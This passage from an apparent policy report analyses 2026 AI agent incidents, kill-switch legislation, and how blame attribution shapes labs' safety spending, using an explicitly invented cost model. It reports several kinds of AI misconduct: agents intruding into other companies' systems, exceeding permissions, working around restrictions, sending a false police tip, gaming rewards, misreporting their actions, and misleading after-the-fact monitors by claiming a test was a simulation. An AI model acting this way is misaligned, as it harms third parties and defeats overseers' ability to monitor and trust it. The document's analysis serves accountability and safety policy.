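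A public promise can still have legal consequences. A company that advertised its compliance but skipped the audits might have to answer to the FTC for misleading its customers. But Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and left out the FTC. Those agencies fit an account in which criminals deliberately misuse a good product better than one in which its maker was careless.

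### Whether the wording moved lawmakers

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act repeated the rogue story, but that doesn't show that the story led them to the remedy. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight before OpenAI took responsibility. That draft already included the "loss-of-control scenario", the exemption for tests and the penalties of $20 million a day, so OpenAI's July post cannot have shaped them.

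Some of the ideas are older still. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, S. 2938, that also defines a "loss-of-control scenario", according to a summary by Congress Docket. OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules on 2 June 2026, the same week as a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s, in which advocates keep solutions ready and attach them to whatever crisis comes along.

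Lawmakers also had reasons to support a kill switch that were unrelated to OpenAI's wording. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems. The same intrusion also led lawmakers to different remedies. By mid-September senators could choose between Kennedy's emergency button, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawmakers had already responded to deepfakes at a New Jersey school, although no story had named the software's developer.

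The account of the intrusion could still have affected how much attention the bill received, how its sponsors defended it and which colleagues signed on. In a review of research on ideas and policy making, Campbell (2002) complained that scholars often fail to specify how an idea is supposed to affect a policy. For the AI Kill Switch Act, the most direct evidence would be the sponsors' emails and successive drafts of the bill. The case for influence would be much stronger if a provision appeared only after staff had read a particular account and referred to it in their notes.

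An experiment could test whether wording can change which remedies lawmakers prefer. Researchers could give congressional staff the same facts about the intrusion, with a summary that began either "a model went rogue" or "OpenAI ran a test without its monitors", and ask them to rank a kill switch, audits and liability. With one person from each of the 535 offices, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points in support for one remedy. If only a fifth of the offices replied, the difference would have to be about 27 points. The study would miss small effects of wording, like those in several of the blame experiments.

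Comparing lawmakers' behaviour before and after OpenAI's August report would be less reliable, because the report both changed the wording and added new facts. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu is now also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, as Stone's theory would predict once people came to see the intrusion as carelessness. But Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents in the meantime, and the FRONTIER Act had already proposed audits in July.

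A change to the clause that exempts structured testing would be a clearer sign, since the August report showed clearly that the trouble had started in tests. The clause was still in the bill in late November, but a bill's text seldom changes before its committee considers it.

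## How attribution changes what labs spend on safety

Congress had passed neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act by the end of November 2026. A lab's safety spending therefore still depends largely on how much it expects a failure to cost. Describing failures as automated could lower that expected cost by leading people to demand less of the company. A simple model from the economics of accidents shows how much difference this could make.

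### A model of accident costs

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard model in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (Journal of Legal Studies, 1980). People whose activities might injure others can pay for precautions, and Shavell assumed that they spend whatever amount minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. For a laboratory, that combined cost is

x + a·p(x)·D

In this formula, *x* is the amount the lab spends on safety, *D* is the harm an incident would do, and *p(x)* is the probability of an incident, which falls as spending rises. The attribution share, *a*, is the fraction of the incident's total cost that the lab expects to bear through compensation, fines, repairs and lost customers. Under strict liability, Shavell's injurer pays for all the harm, so *a* is 1. If the lab expects victims or the public to bear half the cost, *a* is 0.5.

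Suppose an incident would do $1 billion of harm. A lab that spends nothing on safety has a 10 per cent chance of an incident, and every $13.9 million it spends halves that risk. If the lab spends *x* million dollars, the probability of an incident is p(x) = 0.10·e^(−0.05x). The figures and the smooth curve are invented, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate any real lab's budget.

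The lab should keep spending until the last million saves it only a million. The first million lowers the risk from 10 to about 9.5 per cent, which prevents $4.9 million of expected harm. A lab that bears all the harm gains from spending that million, but one that bears a fifth of the harm saves only $0.98 million and is better off not spending it. For any attribution share a above 0.2, the best amount is 20·ln(5a) million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm.

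| Attribution share | Lab's best spending ($ million) | Risk of an incident | Lab's expected cost ($ million) | Everyone's expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 2% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 4% | 38.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.5, with $200 million of publicity value | 8.1 | 6.7% | 28.1 | 74.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10% | 20.0 | 100.0 |

As the attribution share falls, the lab saves money, but the total expected cost to everyone rises, and it rises faster at lower shares. Cutting the share from 1 to 0.5 adds about $6 million to that total, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2 adds about $42 million.

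A small change in blame therefore affects safety spending most at a lab that already bears little of the harm. A lab whose share drops from 1 to 0.9 spends $2.1 million less, while one whose share drops from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts its entire safety budget of $8.1 million. The three mock jurors who disagreed about where to place an AI's fault left the company with 55, 47 and 30 per cent. If those were attribution shares, the company would spend $20.2 million, $17.1 million or $8.1 million.

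The row with publicity value represents Klonick's charge that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement. If each incident brings the lab $200 million in publicity, the lab's cost per incident falls from $500 million to $300 million. (The last column assumes that rivals lose what the lab gains, so the publicity creates no overall wealth.) If the publicity were worth $300 million, the lab would spend nothing on safety. But the row only shows what would follow if her charge is right, and there is some evidence against it. The intrusion had become a costly public relations crisis for OpenAI by August, and in the brand experiments customers were less forgiving of algorithms that seemed human.

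Framing can change only part of the attribution share. The agents had entered OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, so OpenAI had to pay to repair its own systems no matter whom the public blamed.

### What the cost model leaves out

A company can't pay more than it owns, so a lab with $400 million would treat the $1,000 million disaster as a $400 million one. It would spend $13.9 million on safety even if it expected courts to hold it responsible for everything, and the risk of the disaster would then be 5 per cent instead of 2. This limit matters most for the catastrophes that worry lawmakers, because the harm could exceed the value of any company. In those cases, changing the words in a news report would make little difference to what victims could collect.

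By contrast, a clear negligence standard can protect safety spending from shifts in blame. Suppose a court would accept $32.2 million as reasonable care, and a lab that spends this much owes nothing. A lab with an attribution share of 0.5 could spend $18.3 million and expect to pay another $20 million for accidents, or spend $32.2 million and expect to pay nothing for them. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so this lab is as careful as one that bears all the harm. It would choose to be negligent only if its share fell below about 0.37. The standard protects spending only if courts can work out what a careful lab would have done. A company that persuades a court that no careful lab could have controlled its model gets a lower standard, which may be worth more to it than a smaller share of the damages.

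The people who run a lab may also care about harm they will never have to pay for. If they gave outsiders' losses half as much weight as the company's own, a lab with an attribution share of 0.2 would spend $22 million on safety instead of nothing. Two labs that face the same laws and press coverage can therefore behave very differently.

Competition can cancel out the effect of attribution on safety spending. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, NYU professor Justin Cappos explains that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own, which he calls "the fundamental dilemma". If every dollar a lab spent on safety also lost it a dollar of business to a faster rival, a lab with a full attribution share would spend only $18.3 million. Halving its share would cut spending by the same amount. However, a lab loses less by delaying if its rivals slow down at the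 same time, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in the second half of 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI later reported that it had paused its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

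OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors now check each model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The most serious alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as running the models.

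*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The extra work may have helped, but it's impossible to say how much without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra.

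On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests, and on 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in a separate test. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic made a broader disclosure on 9 October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it listed cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted forms on real websites or worked around restrictions, and said the impact had been minimal. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until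 it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve models' capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

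### Why the labs acted

Blame, fear of regulation, the companies' own aims and the incidents themselves could each explain these steps. We can't tell which from the amount a lab spends, because the cost model multiplies the attribution share by the risk. Doubling a lab's estimate of its risk therefore raises its spending as much as doubling its attribution share. With a starting share of 0.5, either change raises spending from $18.3 million to $32.2 million. An intrusion tends to cause both changes, since the lab learns that its tests are dangerous just as outsiders start asking who is responsible.

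The order of events suggests that OpenAI took its first steps because of what it had learned. It restricted its research clusters straight away, two months before the first of the lawsuits and the White House accord. It had previously kept its monitors mainly for the work it considered most dangerous, so it seems to have extended them to tests because it had underestimated the risk. Outside pressure may still have contributed, because the AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI's admission.

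OpenAI also gave a reason for the pause that was unrelated to blame. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its new Astra models might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the highest level in its own safety rules, and it first cited this when it told reporters about the pause. A company can relax rules it wrote itself, but these rules seem to have given staff grounds to slow down.

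Anthropic's behaviour in July is even harder to explain as a response to blame. It began searching its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, although nobody had accused it of anything similar. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, and a later search of 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth. It may have feared that somebody else would find the incidents first, but a company concerned only with its reputation might have preferred not to look.

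Some of Anthropic's safety spending also predates the summer's publicity. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 per cent of the tasks. In the same period it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These steps suggest that the company's own aims influenced its spending, though Anthropic described them on 31 August, when it had good reason to want to look diligent. Those aims include profit, and an AI that cheats on its tasks is a worse product. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done.

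Fear of regulation is most plausible as a motive in late September. The day before technology executives signed the White House accord, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Showing restraint then would have helped the case for letting companies police themselves. But OpenAI had planned an October launch, so it had to decide at about that time anyway.

Anthropic's November delay is the most ambiguous case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that six weeks was substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and had other work to do before the next. Another replied that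 the company was also moving researchers to safety work, which is expensive. The transfers are better evidence of sincerity than the delay, because more than 100 employees would know if they hadn't happened. They don't reveal the motive, though, since several nonprofits had by then sued Anthropic and its competitors to stop the development of such models.

The incidents probably explain most of what happened in July and August, and the companies' own standards and commercial interests explain much of the rest. Outside pressure seems more likely to have affected the timing and publicity. OpenAI made its first changes while its public account still described the models as "hyperfocused", so an automated framing didn't remove its reasons to act. But critics rejected that framing within days, so it is unknown what OpenAI would have done if everyone had believed it.

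Labs also keep taking voluntary steps only as long as they have reasons to. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for holding back the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for that decision. A lab with a less cautious head of safety, or a rival two weeks ahead, might have released it.

### How the diagnosis steers the money

A lab that pays for all the harm its failures cause can still spend its safety budget on the wrong thing. How the lab labels a failure affects which team gets the money, and each label can leave out something important about the failure.

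| Diagnosis | Where money tends to go | What the diagnosis can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "Misaligned model" | Training, and tests of behaviour before release | Who designed and approved the training tasks |
| "Misconfigured test" | Isolation, monitoring, rules for testing partners | Why the model did damage once it had access |
| "Misuse" | Filters, and resistance to users' tricks | What the model does when nobody is misusing it |

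Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the same incidents within six weeks. In July it said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. By the end of August it attributed them to both security and alignment problems. On 9 September it withdrew the July explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

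The change came partly from an experiment in which researchers returned Claude Mythos 5 to earlier points in the most serious incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic points out that closing the internet connection would have prevented that incident, but this would have left a model that was willing to attack real companies.

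The UK AISI test shows the limits of the "misconfigured test" diagnosis more directly. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no faulty setting to repair. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute turned off internet access in later tests, but many customers buy AI agents because the agents can use the internet.

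Better training is also not enough on its own. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Suppose that one test in 1,000 accidentally has an open internet connection. The older model would then do serious harm in 8 tests out of 10,000, and the newer ones in 3. If the lab also halved the number of open connections, the figure for the newer models would fall to 1.5. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not match behaviour in the real world, so the exact rates mean little, but the effects of better training and fewer open connections multiply.

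Some security spending also depends on alignment. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's persuasive claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. A lab that treated the incident purely as a security failure might have spent more on the after-the-event monitors.

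Defences against misuse differ from both of these remedies. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its restrictions) and trained it so that the company can adjust its behaviour for users who seem high-risk. These measures would help against a criminal who wants to hack a hospital, but they would have done nothing in July, when OpenAI was the user and had asked for hacking. For this reason, the company lists misuse and misalignment as separate threats.

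Calling a model "misaligned" can also make a failure sound automated if the explanation stops there. Anthropic's explanation went further and showed that people had chosen how many training tasks to produce and how carefully to check them. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than its systems could check them, and some human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. To test the effect of such tasks, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic thinks its own faulty tasks may have contributed to the July incidents, though it hasn't traced them to a single cause.

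The false police tip can also be blamed on either the model or its instructions. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training. But somebody had also told the model to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected live webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but Anthropic acknowledged that they did not rule out submitting forms. Many webpages contain forms, so it was predictable that the model would fill some in. A lab that only retrained the model could leave a similar gap in its next set of instructions.

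OpenAI's August plan covered staff conduct more explicitly. Besides security and alignment, it listed changes to incident response, including clearer rules about when to report a concern, which teams must act, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. These changes address the missed warning in May, and a lab that blamed only the model would have had no reason to pay for them.

### Blameless review and sanctions

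Reporting rules work only if people follow them, and employees who expect punishment may keep quiet. Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Many software companies have copied the principle in "blameless" reviews, where staff work out how a failure happened without looking for someone to punish.

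In aviation, federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. This gives individuals some protection when they are honest with investigators, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. Airlines still pay for the harm, because bereaved families can sue them using other evidence.

This separation matters because review and sanctions affect different parts of the cost model. Sanctions raise the attribution share, while the lab learns from a good review which precautions work. Suppose the review makes each dollar of safety spending twice as effective.

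| | Attribution share 1 | Attribution share 0.5 | Attribution share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | $32.2 million, 2% risk | $18.3 million, 4% risk | Nothing, 10% risk |
| With review | $23.0 million, 1% risk | $16.1 million, 2% risk | Nothing, 10% risk |

With these invented figures, review is useful enough that society could halve the company's share to get it and end up with the same risk at lower cost. But if the company gets near-total immunity in exchange, it has no reason to act on what it learns. The best result comes from keeping the company fully responsible and protecting employees who report.

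Such protection might have helped at OpenAI if the people who noticed the May warning signs were afraid to raise them more widely, but no published evidence suggests that they were. If the New York Times is right that executives ignored staff concerns about security, then employees did speak up, and promising them immunity would have changed little. Sanctions are better than immunity at giving executives a reason to listen.

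Aviation's system also depends on outsiders such as NASA, which doesn't operate an airline, and the NTSB, which can demand records. A laboratory that reviews its own failure decides which questions to ask. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. OpenAI's reviewers could look at only one week of events. Neither company gave METR power to impose consequences, so both arrangements provide the questioning Bovens describes but not the possibility of sanctions.

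### Whether disclosure is punished

The false police tip is a good test, because Anthropic could probably have kept it secret. The police website had marked the tip as spam and not passed it on, so the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. All the criticism that followed therefore resulted from Anthropic's honesty as well as its mistake.

The police criticized Anthropic, saying that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement, and newspapers around the world reported that an Anthropic model had invented a murder tip. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police objected especially to the company taking two months to detect and report the incident. The police wanted faster disclosure, but a company that reads only the headlines might still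 conclude that saying nothing is safer.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a lab $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding one costs $300 million if somebody else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $30 million, so hiding it is cheaper. Disclosure becomes cheaper if the chance of exposure rises above one in six, or if the cost of being caught rises above $500 million. A regulator can therefore encourage disclosure by looking harder for hidden incidents, by punishing concealment more heavily, or by reducing penalties for companies that report their own failures.

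Outsiders already make some AI failures more likely to become public. Hugging Face announced the July break-in itself, and UK AISI published its own report on Mythos 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A lab can usually expect an incident to stay private if its model submits a form that a spam filter catches, but not if the model damages another company's systems or misbehaves in somebody else's test.

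OpenAI's August report also added to the company's legal risk, because its admissions could help the FTC's investigators and the plaintiffs now suing OpenAI. Lawyers at other labs will have noticed. A reduced penalty for self-reporting could offset some of this risk, as long as victims such as Hugging Face don't receive less as a result.

Pressure to disclose quickly can also make reports less accurate. Anthropic says its wish to publish promptly in July limited its first analysis, which turned out to be wrong about the cause. If critics treat every correction as proof of an earlier cover-up, companies will either delay their reports or stand by their first explanation. Aviation investigators usually publish the basic facts within weeks and the probable cause a year or more later. A reporting rule for AI could likewise require a lab to say promptly what happened, whom it affected and who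 had approved the work, and give it longer to explain why the model behaved as it did.
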